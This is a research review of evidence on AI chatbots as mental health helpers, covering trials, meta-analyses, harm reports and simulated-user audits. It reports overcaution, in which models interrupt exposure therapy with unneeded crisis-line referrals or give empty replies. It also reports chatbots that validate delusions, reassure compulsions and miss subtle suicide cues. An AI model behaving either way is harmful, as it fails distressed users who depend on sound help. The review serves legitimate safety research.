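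Staff stepped in 28 times for 106 users, or about once for every 1,000 messages users sent. They did so 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as ones that gave medical advice. The trial therefore measured the effect of Therabot supervised by a research team. Without the team, the average might have been similar, but some of those 28 problems could have ended badly.

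A chatbot for students in general had smaller effects. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to six weeks with the Flourish app or to a waiting list. The app's chatbot talks with students about their feelings and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. By the end, app users reported more positive emotions than students on the waiting list (d = 0.33). They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience, but not on depression, anxiety or stress. The trial tested about a dozen outcomes and most of the favourable trends were barely statistically significant, so chance may explain some of them. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

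Another trial tested Wysa with NHS patients who were waiting for therapy. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But the trial had only 76 patients and lost touch with 30 of them, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

Meta-analyses give steadier results. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) summarises one that covered 18 trials and 3,477 people. Two more, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, are from 2026. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) separated rule-based chatbots from generative ones. Positive numbers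 in the table mean that people with a chatbot did better than the comparison group, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 18 trials, summarised in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
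| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | not covered |
| Du and colleagues, rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues, generative | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

For depression, the estimates for chatbots run from about a third to two thirds of the 0.73 for psychotherapy. The trials differ in their participants and control groups, so this isn't a fair comparison between chatbots and therapists. Du and colleagues found only three studies of generative chatbots for depression and five for anxiety, which is why the intervals for those chatbots are so wide.

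### Comparisons with something other than waiting

Trials with waiting lists probably overstate the benefit, because people on the list may put off seeking other help and people with a new app may expect to feel better. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the chatbot Ash, cites a placebo effect of 0.28 for digital interventions. That is as large as the average benefit for depression in the meta-analysis of 18 trials.

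A more demanding comparison group does something that might also help, such as reading a self-help book. In the studies Du and colleagues pooled, rule-based chatbots did better than books for depression by 0.24, but the interval ran from −0.98 to 1.45, so chatbots could be much better or much worse than a book.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A representative sample of 2,302 British people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in their instructions and in how much information they had about the user. The control group also talked to GPT-4o, but about hobbies and interests.

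Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue reported following the AI's advice. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies, and just after the conversation it had been slightly worse. So talking to an AI about a problem may improve well-being no more than talking to it about something pleasant.

The trial had no comparison group without a conversation, so it couldn't show whether both conversations helped. The two groups also differed less than the design suggests, since 60% of the hobby group reported following some advice from the chatbot. And a single conversation with people who weren't seeking help is weak evidence of how weeks of support would affect someone who is depressed.

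### One chatbot against another

A trial comparing a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT comes closest to testing the dodo bird verdict for AI helpers. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, studied 147 adults for three weeks. Of these, 44 used ChatMind, which guides people towards small steps that might improve their situation. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 got no treatment. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions.

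PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (d = 0.47) and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). On a second depression scale, and on anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot did significantly better than no treatment. The two chatbots' effects on the PHQ-9 differed by only d = 0.03, with an interval from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the size of the groups. When two groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the 95% interval for a small d extends in each direction by roughly

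1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With groups of 44 and 60, a trial that finds no difference between the two chatbots still has an uncertainty of 0.39 either way. This is nearly as large as the benefit of either chatbot over no treatment. If ChatGPT's true benefit is 0.44, a finding of no difference is compatible with ChatMind helping about twice as much or hardly at all.

Kuta planned the trial as a pilot and says it was too small to detect modest differences, so it would be a mistake to call its result a dodo bird verdict for chatbots. The estimate for CBT against other therapies for depression drew on 41 comparisons, and its interval ran only from −0.10 to 0.08. A single trial of two chatbots would need about 770 people in each group, with no dropouts, to get an interval of 0.1 either way.

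Dropout makes the result even less certain. Only 92 of the 147 participants filled in the final questionnaires. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group, perhaps partly because ChatMind required a promotional code. When Kuta analysed only the people who had followed the plan, the ChatGPT group had slightly better results on depression.

The evidence comparing types of chatbot is also inconclusive. Du and colleagues estimated that generative chatbots did better than rule-based ones by 0.10 for depression (interval −0.57 to 0.75) and by 0.53 for anxiety (interval −0.26 to 1.31). These estimates mostly compare results from separate studies, a weakness they share with Smith and Glass's comparison of therapies. Another meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, pooled five studies of psychosomatic symptoms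 in young people and found that chatbots retrieving their replies from a prepared set did better than generative or rule-based ones.

Scripted chatbots also set a higher standard than one might expect. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that in the first trial of Woebot, students who used it for two weeks did better on depression than students who received only information (d of about 0.44). ChatGPT's advantage over no treatment in Kuta's trial was the same size.

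There is some reason to doubt that all chatbots are equally effective. *Therapeutic Interaction Features* found that 87% of the variation between the results of its 11 trials was beyond what chance would explain (I²), though this fell to 60% when one early trial was left out. Its prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, comparable setting, ran from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. Differences between chatbots may account for part of that range, but so may differences between participants or control groups.

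### AI helpers against human helpers

In the largest trial comparing an AI helper with a human alternative, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports that anxiety scores on the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21, improved by 2.17 points more with the AI than with group therapy and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. These differences correspond to an effect size (d) of about 0.45, judging by the spread of scores in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which appears to analyse the same trial.

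The figures also imply that group therapy did no better for anxiety than a waiting list. The AI therefore outperformed a human treatment that seems not to have worked for these students' anxiety, and the trial doesn't show how it would compare with an effective one. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 58% no longer had them after using the AI, compared with 14% after group therapy and 10% on the waiting list, according to ConsultantLive. For depression, the AI did about as well as group therapy and 2 points better than the waiting list on the PHQ-9. Post-traumatic symptoms did not differ between the groups.

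A university news release on EurekAlert! describes the platform in this trial, Kai.ai, as a hybrid with a human support team available day and night. The system alerts the team if it detects acute distress or risk. As with Therabot, the results may not apply to an AI helper without human support.

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small Chinese trial, assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment for four weeks. The counsellors were trained psychology and psychiatry undergraduates who pretended to be an AI, so both kinds of help were presented as coming from an AI. Anxiety fell by 3.6 points with the counsellors and 1.9 points with the chatbot, but neither group did significantly better than the people without treatment. Participants rated the benefit they got from the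 counsellors at 63.7 out of 75 on average, compared with 54.0 for the chatbot.

Since both groups believed they were talking to an AI, a dislike of machines can't explain the gap in ratings. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and with 30 people per group the uncertainty is about 0.5 either way. Some participants also found the counsellors' replies mechanical, probably because the counsellors were imitating an AI.

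People's preferences complicate these comparisons. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Most chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, so many did not get the partner they wanted. They ran the experiment once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Opus 4.6.

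People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not find their partner more empathic or enjoyable. An automated judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had chosen it, so the two groups apparently differed in how they received the replies.

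This matters for trials because people who volunteer to try a chatbot have usually chosen it in some sense. Participants in Kuta's trial began with favourable views of AI therapy, and those with more favourable views were more likely to complete the final survey. A health service that offers a chatbot to people who asked for a therapist might get worse results. However, Shi and colleagues measured opinions of a short conversation, and the human partners were untrained strangers, so we don't know whether choice affects recovery in the same way.

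Talking to an AI also made people more likely to want one next time. About 70% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI for a future conversation of this kind, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans. If this leads some people to stop looking for human help, comparing symptom scores after a few weeks is unlikely to capture the consequences.

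None of these trials compared a current AI system with individual therapy from a qualified therapist, which is the comparison Kabrel asks for. The pooled results don't fill this gap either. Du and colleagues had only three studies comparing generative chatbots with human care for anxiety, and their interval, from −2.22 to 4.12, rules out almost nothing. AI helpers may on average be better than therapists, worse or about the same.

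### People the trials leave out

Many trials exclude the people most likely to come to serious harm. The study of Ash excluded anyone with a psychotic disorder, a severe drug or alcohol problem or active suicidal thoughts. Huang and colleagues excluded people with a diagnosed mental illness or a recent suicide attempt, and Kuta excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The Israeli trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders. Du and colleagues left people at risk of suicide out of their meta-analysis.

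Researchers have good ethical reasons to exclude high-risk people, such as those who are suicidal, from trials of untested chatbots. But general assistants are open to everyone, so the average result in a trial comes from a lower-risk group than the people who use them.

Other people never enter a trial. The Wysa trial's researchers screened 2,161 patients and found 76 who were eligible, willing and ready to take part, less than 4% of the patients the service might have wanted to help.

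Most trials are also short. Kuta's lasted three weeks, and the Woebot trial in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* lasted two, with no follow-up. In the meta-analysis of 18 trials, the benefits peaked at about eight weeks, and after three months the effects on depression and anxiety were not substantial. Short trials may partly measure a lift in mood that fades, as it did in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They also end too soon to show whether people become dependent over many months.

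### Reports of people getting worse

The study of Ash is one of the few to report how many people deteriorated. Hull and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that makes Ash, followed 305 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. After six weeks, 5 of the 218 people with scores had deteriorated on depression (2.3%) and 4 on anxiety (1.8%). Three people had deteriorated on both.

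These rates are low, but the study had no control group. It also included only people who had filled in at least one later questionnaire, which removed the earliest dropouts. Another 87 people had no score at six weeks. If 10% of them got worse on depression, the overall rate would be about 4.5%. Even among the 218, the interval from chance alone runs from about 1% to 5%.

In the same study, depression improved by an average of 0.93 standard deviations between the start and week ten. Despite this good average, many participants did not respond. When Hull and colleagues grouped participants by the course of their symptoms, 48% were in the non-responding group.

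Other trials report harm in ways that are hard to compare.

| Study | People who used an AI | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and colleagues (Ash) | 305 | deterioration in 5 of 218 on depression and 4 of 218 on anxiety |
| Heinz and colleagues (Therabot) | 106 | 15 interventions over safety and 13 corrected replies |
| Kuta (ChatMind and ChatGPT) | 104 | no safety incidents or adverse events |
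| Huang and colleagues (GPT-3.5 chatbot) | 30 | no adverse events |
| Luettgau and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 2,302 | potentially harmful replies to 22 people, all blocked by a filter |

"No adverse events" usually means that nobody reported one and the researchers didn't notice one. Someone whose depression slowly worsened might never mention it. Researchers could find such cases by counting how many people in each group show reliable deterioration on the questionnaires the trials already collect. Even then, trials with a hundred or so users would reveal little about a harm that affects one in 1,000.

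Luettgau and colleagues provide the most informative figures on harmful replies because an automated filter checked every message before participants saw it. Without the filter, about 1% of people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply in a 20-minute conversation. Instructing GPT-4o to put safety first did not measurably reduce this share. People might well have acted on such replies, because even among participants who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the AI's advice.

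## Serious harms in conversations with AI helpers

Trials of AI helpers leave out many of the people in most danger, so researchers have to study serious harms by counting risky conversations, collecting individual cases and testing chatbots on simulated users. The results show that AI helpers sometimes respond very badly to people in serious trouble, and that some systems do so far more often than others. Nobody knows how many people these responses have harmed.

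### The state of the research

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. The reviewers identified 22 types of harm in the 32 articles that were essays or theoretical papers. Those 32 articles mentioned data privacy most often (13), followed by false information and bias (12 each). Nine mentioned the danger to people who are suicidal or have other severe conditions. These counts reflect what researchers worry about, which may differ from what happens to users. Diel and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how often these harms occur and how much they affect people.

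The other 87 articles fall into four groups.

| Topic | Articles | Main kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for mental health support | 29 | replies to invented messages (18 articles) | chatbots can reply badly, with unknown effects on users |
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | correlations at a single point in time (19) | dependence goes together with depression and loneliness |
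| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | correlations (5) and experiments (3) | people do worse on later tasks |
| Psychosis | 7 | theory (6) | mostly hypotheses |

The evidence is therefore strongest for one of the milder harms and weakest for one of the most severe. This is partly unavoidable, because no ethics committee would let researchers assign people with delusions to a chatbot that might encourage those delusions.

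Some of the better studies of dependence suggest that chatbots do not simply make people ill. In one study of 3,843 adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, which would produce a correlation between chatbot use and unhappiness even if chatbots had no effect on them.

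Diel and colleagues excluded articles about benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also included preprints and did not rate the quality of the studies.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

The largest numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Using a figure of 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that these shares equal 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. The groups overlap, so adding these figures would count some people more than once.

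Estimates of something this rare depend heavily on how accurately OpenAI detects it. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches four in five of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it will flag 0.07% of users in total, and over 40% of those will be false alarms. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

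These figures measure how many people bring a serious problem to the system, not how many people it harmed. Many of these users would have been in the same state without it. Platformer reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

To estimate how many people are harmed, we would need to know how often users with signs of suicidal planning receive a bad reply and how often a bad reply makes things worse. If both rates were 1%, 120 of the 1.2 million such users would be harmed each week. If both were 10%, the number would be 12,000. Nobody has measured either rate for these users, and the same conversations may also have prevented some deaths.

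### Case reports and lawsuits

Reports of individual cases describe real people, but they are a poor guide to how often such things happen.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* mentions a 2024 case in which a 14-year-old user of Character.AI died by suicide and legal action followed. In both cases, the chatbot's role in the death is an allegation. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). The investigation shows official concern but doesn't prove harm.

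NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot may have given her a way to keep her thoughts from people who could have stepped in, or she might otherwise have told nobody at all. The case is not enough to establish which is true, but it shows that someone can disclose a serious danger to an AI helper without any person finding out. A therapist who heard the same thing would usually have had a duty to act.

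Other cases involve delusions. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, users describe losing touch with reality while using ChatGPT. Doctors have published cases too, and *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews clinical reports up to March 2026, drawing on 35 sources. It covers psychiatric symptoms that appeared around the time of chatbot use, but timing alone can't show that the chatbot caused them. Someone becoming manic, for example, may sleep less, talk more and spend whole nights with a chatbot because of the mania.

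These collections of cases are small compared with the number of users. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles that contained only 36 separate cases. We can't calculate a rate by dividing 36 by the number of users, because most cases never reach the news.

A death after a conversation also does not show that the conversation contributed to it. Worldwide, roughly nine people per 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its 800 million users resembled the general population, about 70,000 of them would still die by suicide in a year, and some of those people would have talked to it about how they felt.

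For the same reason, counting cases is a bad way to compare systems. A chatbot with a hundred times as many users will probably appear in many more news stories even if it is safer. If the transcript is available, a case can establish that a system gave a certain reply to a person in a certain state, which is reason enough to look for the same failure elsewhere.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while ChatGPT was becoming more of a confidant, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for users in psychological distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. A lack of known cases from a period when companies were not looking for them is weak evidence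 of safety.

### People whom an AI may have helped

Some people probably get through a crisis because an AI helper is available. It answers at any hour, and someone too ashamed to phone a crisis line may be willing to type to it. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* notes reports of both benefit and harm and finds the evidence inconclusive.

News coverage probably misses most of the people who benefit from these conversations. A death may lead to an inquest or a lawsuit, but a person who decides to go to bed and call a friend in the morning leaves no public record. The published cases therefore overstate harm relative to help, by an unknown amount.

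But users' gratitude isn't strong evidence of benefit. Suicidal crises often pass without help, and a person who was talking to a chatbot when one passed may credit the chatbot. Many people who received debriefing after a trauma also said it had helped. Even if a chatbot saves many more people than it harms, the harm may still be preventable.

Limited evidence suggests that serious harm is uncommon for ordinary users. Diel and colleagues found only one survey on mental health support relevant to how often people encounter harmful content, and the figure was low. But we can infer little from an average user's experience about the small group at most risk.

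### An audit of nine chatbots

Simulations avoid some of these problems because researchers can test every system with the same difficult simulated person. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, did this with nine models: two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, plus Llama 3.1.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the users. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting kinds of user talked to each chatbot three times, giving 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

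In their preprint *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for chatbot replies that would be kind to most people but reinforce a particular illness. They give the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks whether an object is contaminated. The chatbot says it is fine, and the user's relief makes them more likely to ask again, so the compulsion persists. If a user thinks the neighbours are spying, a sympathetic chatbot may draw out a more elaborate version of the belief and then sympathise with that.

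The chatbots' scores differed considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except Grok's. Scores were highest with simulated psychosis and mania, and they rose as conversations went on. When the simulated user was psychologically healthy, the chatbots' behavior was much less concerning.

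The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower (less concerning) than without the replacement. So a bad reply seems to make further bad replies more likely, though the effect is modest.

Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the automated judge's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated with each other at 0.41. The judge is about as reliable as a single clinician, so its scores are not very reliable for any one reply but are good enough for averages over many conversations.

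A more specific worry is that Anthropic made the simulated user, the judge and the winning chatbot. The researchers repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They treat the matter as settled because 1.9 is still below GPT-5's 3.02. But they re-audited only Claude, and the other chatbots might have scored differently with the new auditor. Claude's lead is probably real, since the original gap was large, but its size is uncertain.

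The scores also don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure, and each conversation stopped once they judged that they had succeeded. The researchers tested the models without the safety layers that companies add to their products. All nine models are now more than a year old.

### Tests on suicide and delusions

Chatbots usually respond better to an open statement of danger than to a hint. Diel and colleagues report that chatbots typically give adequate safety information when someone asks about suicide directly. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) describes tests of six leading models by the company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

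Chatbots' responses to delusions show the same pattern. Diel and colleagues describe a study by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several chatbots. The chatbots differed in how much they reinforced the delusions, and they reinforced them more when the user only implied the belief. The study compared only the chatbots' replies and did not measure anyone's beliefs.

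*ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a test in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave OpenAI's health tool 16 variations of each case. The tool's crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when the user had described a specific plan for self-harm.

Long conversations are a particular weakness of AI helpers. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a test of 27 models on medical conversations in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 as the conversations continued. It also cites a simulation in which 34.4% of conversations with popular character-based chatbots left the simulated user worse off on psychiatric questionnaires. A language model filled in those questionnaires, so the figure reflects a model's predictions of how a troubled person would react. We can't compare it with the roughly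 5% of clients who get worse in therapy.

Companies' own tests suggest that a new version can fix much of this. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, from August and October 2025, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type. The table shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards.

| Type of conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% |
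| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests, so one would expect a model trained on those standards to do well. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

ABC7 News misinterpreted the 91% figure when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because models were likely to get them wrong, so ChatGPT's real failure rate with suicidal users is unknown and presumably lower.

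Later versions did not keep improving steadily. In *Beyond Simulations*, harmful replies jumped from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Safeguards around the model can also fail. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that ChatGPT did not send parents the warnings it was supposed to. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, writes that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens that same month and called it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas.

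### Harm from overcautious replies

An AI helper can also do harm by being too careful. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD, the client goes over a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes bearable. A helper that keeps interrupting to calm the client down reinforces the client's belief that the memory is too dangerous to face.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Each wrote the therapist's next reply at 250 points in simulated exposure therapy sessions. Three other models judged whether each reply was therapeutically appropriate.

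One client remembers sitting frozen in a car after a crash, facing oncoming traffic. The therapist in the reference version only asks how distressed the client is. Qwen tells the client that they are safe and suggests a slow breath. Gemini does the same and adds that the client can contact the emergency services. When a client recalls a past hostage situation, Gemini advises following the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

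The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services inappropriately. Gemini accounted for 139, Qwen for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Sonnet for 2. GPT-OSS-20B also gave 20 empty or nearly empty replies, 16 of them to clients who seemed close to a crisis.

Nobody measured whether such replies harm patients, and the judges often disagreed about them. The strictest judge gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52, and the most lenient gave 0.90. The strict judge treated the conversation as exposure therapy, while the lenient one seemed to treat it as ordinary emotional support. The difference matters for real users too, because calming someone down is a mistake in the middle of an exposure exercise but may be exactly right for someone who is alone at night and has just told a general assistant about an assault. Trials of debriefing suggest that going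 over a trauma too soon can do harm. A model needs to distinguish these situations, which a rule that always favours caution won't do.

### Do similar systems differ more in severe failures?

The same study is the most direct test of whether systems with similar average quality differ more when the stakes are high. It graded the trauma scenarios by severity and also gave the four models 146 CBT exercises, in which a helper challenges an unhelpful thought and offers a more balanced one. It then repeated 29 of these exercises with a distressing remark added at the start, such as a mention of thoughts of self-harm. Scores run from 0 to 1.

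| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma, routine (12 replies) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Trauma, distressed (57) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Trauma, close to a crisis (175) | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CBT, ordinary (146) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CBT, with added distress (29) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The best and worst models were 0.03 apart on the ordinary CBT exercises and 0.21 apart when distress was added. GPT-OSS-20B left about eight of the 29 exercises incomplete, while the other three models left at most one each, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the trauma scenarios, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.19 for routine replies to 0.42 for clients close to a crisis.

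The study also had a fourth severity level for trauma, imminent risk, where most scores fell sharply. This result deserves little weight because it rests on six replies, and Sonnet's score appears as 0.72 in one place in the paper and 0.33 in another. One of the six was a reply to the hostage memory, although that client was in no danger at the time. A model assigned the severity levels, so the "imminent risk" label may partly reflect how alarming the client's words sounded.

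Part of the widening could also arise because models that all score close to 1 have little room to differ, so any harder task would spread them out. Comparing failure rates avoids some of this problem. If we define a model's failure rate as 1 minus its score, the worst model failed about four times as often as the best in routine trauma scenarios and about five times as often close to a crisis. With only 12 routine replies, that is hardly a change. In the CBT exercises, the ratio rose from less than 2 to about 5. The evidence that differences grow with severity is therefore good for the CBT exercises and weak for the trauma scenarios.

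Sonnet was clearly ahead in the trauma scenarios but fell to third in the distressing CBT exercises, although the paper describes the two rankings as identical. It lost points in the exercises because it often checked on the client's safety after finishing, which the judges counted as interference. Many therapists would consider this check good practice with a client who has just mentioned self-harm, and by that standard the two models that carried on regardless would have done worse.

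The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar pattern. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other chatbots with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse than the others with simulated manic users. Keeman and Keeman likewise found that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had nearly the same average empathy score but differed widely at one moment with a teenager at risk.

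In simulations, models that perform similarly in ordinary conversations can differ greatly in severe ones, and scores on the ordinary ones don't predict which models will fail. Three of the four models tied at 0.96 on the ordinary CBT exercises, and only one of them changed noticeably when the client was more distressed.

No study has measured both how much several AI helpers improve users' symptoms and how often each one seriously harms someone. Kuta's trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT was too small to do so. Ash gave far fewer harmful replies than GPT-5.1, but no trial has compared how much the two systems help people. Counts of harmful replies also don't measure how often users are harmed, because a user can ignore a harmful reply or may come to harm after months of replies that no judge would have flagged.

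## Testing AI helpers for rare harms

A trial can be large enough to show that an AI helper relieves depression but far too small to show how often it seriously harms someone. Researchers can learn more by running larger trials, testing the system with difficult simulated clients, and following real users after release, but none of these methods is reliable enough to use alone.

### How many users a test needs

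Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a share p of its users. The chance that a trial with n users includes no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

In the first Therabot trial, 106 people were given the chatbot. If nobody in a group of that size suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users with no cases. Pooling trials helps only somewhat. The meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials covered 3,477 people. If half of them had a chatbot and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 580.

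This rule assumes that researchers notice every case. If they notice only half, they need 6,000 users instead of 3,000. The rule also doesn't help much with harms such as suicide attempts, which happen to people without a chatbot too. To study those, researchers have to compare rates between groups, which takes many more people. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group needs about

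15.7 ÷ d² people to detect a difference in averages, and

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² people to detect a difference between two rates.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Averages that differ by d = 0.2 | 390 |
| Deterioration in 5% against 10% | 430 |
| A harm to 1% against 2% | 2,300 |
| A harm to 0.1% against 0.2% | 23,500 |
| A harm to 0.01% against 0.02% | 235,000 |

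A good trial can detect ordinary deterioration. But detecting a doubling of a harm that affects one in 1,000 people takes 60 times as many participants as detecting a small difference in averages, and no trial of an AI helper has come close to that size.

### What therapists fail to notice

Therapists spend hours with their clients but are poor at telling who is going to get worse, so close attention to each client may not make up for small numbers. Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict how 550 clients would fare. The therapists expected three to deteriorate, and 40 did, according to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan and colleagues report that a questionnaire did much better when they combined it with rules based on each client's expected progress.

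The therapists' optimism is understandable, because predicting that no client would deteriorate would have been right for about 93% of these clients. But it would also have missed every client who did deteriorate. A safety test that reports only overall accuracy can likewise give a high score to an AI helper that misses every rare harm.

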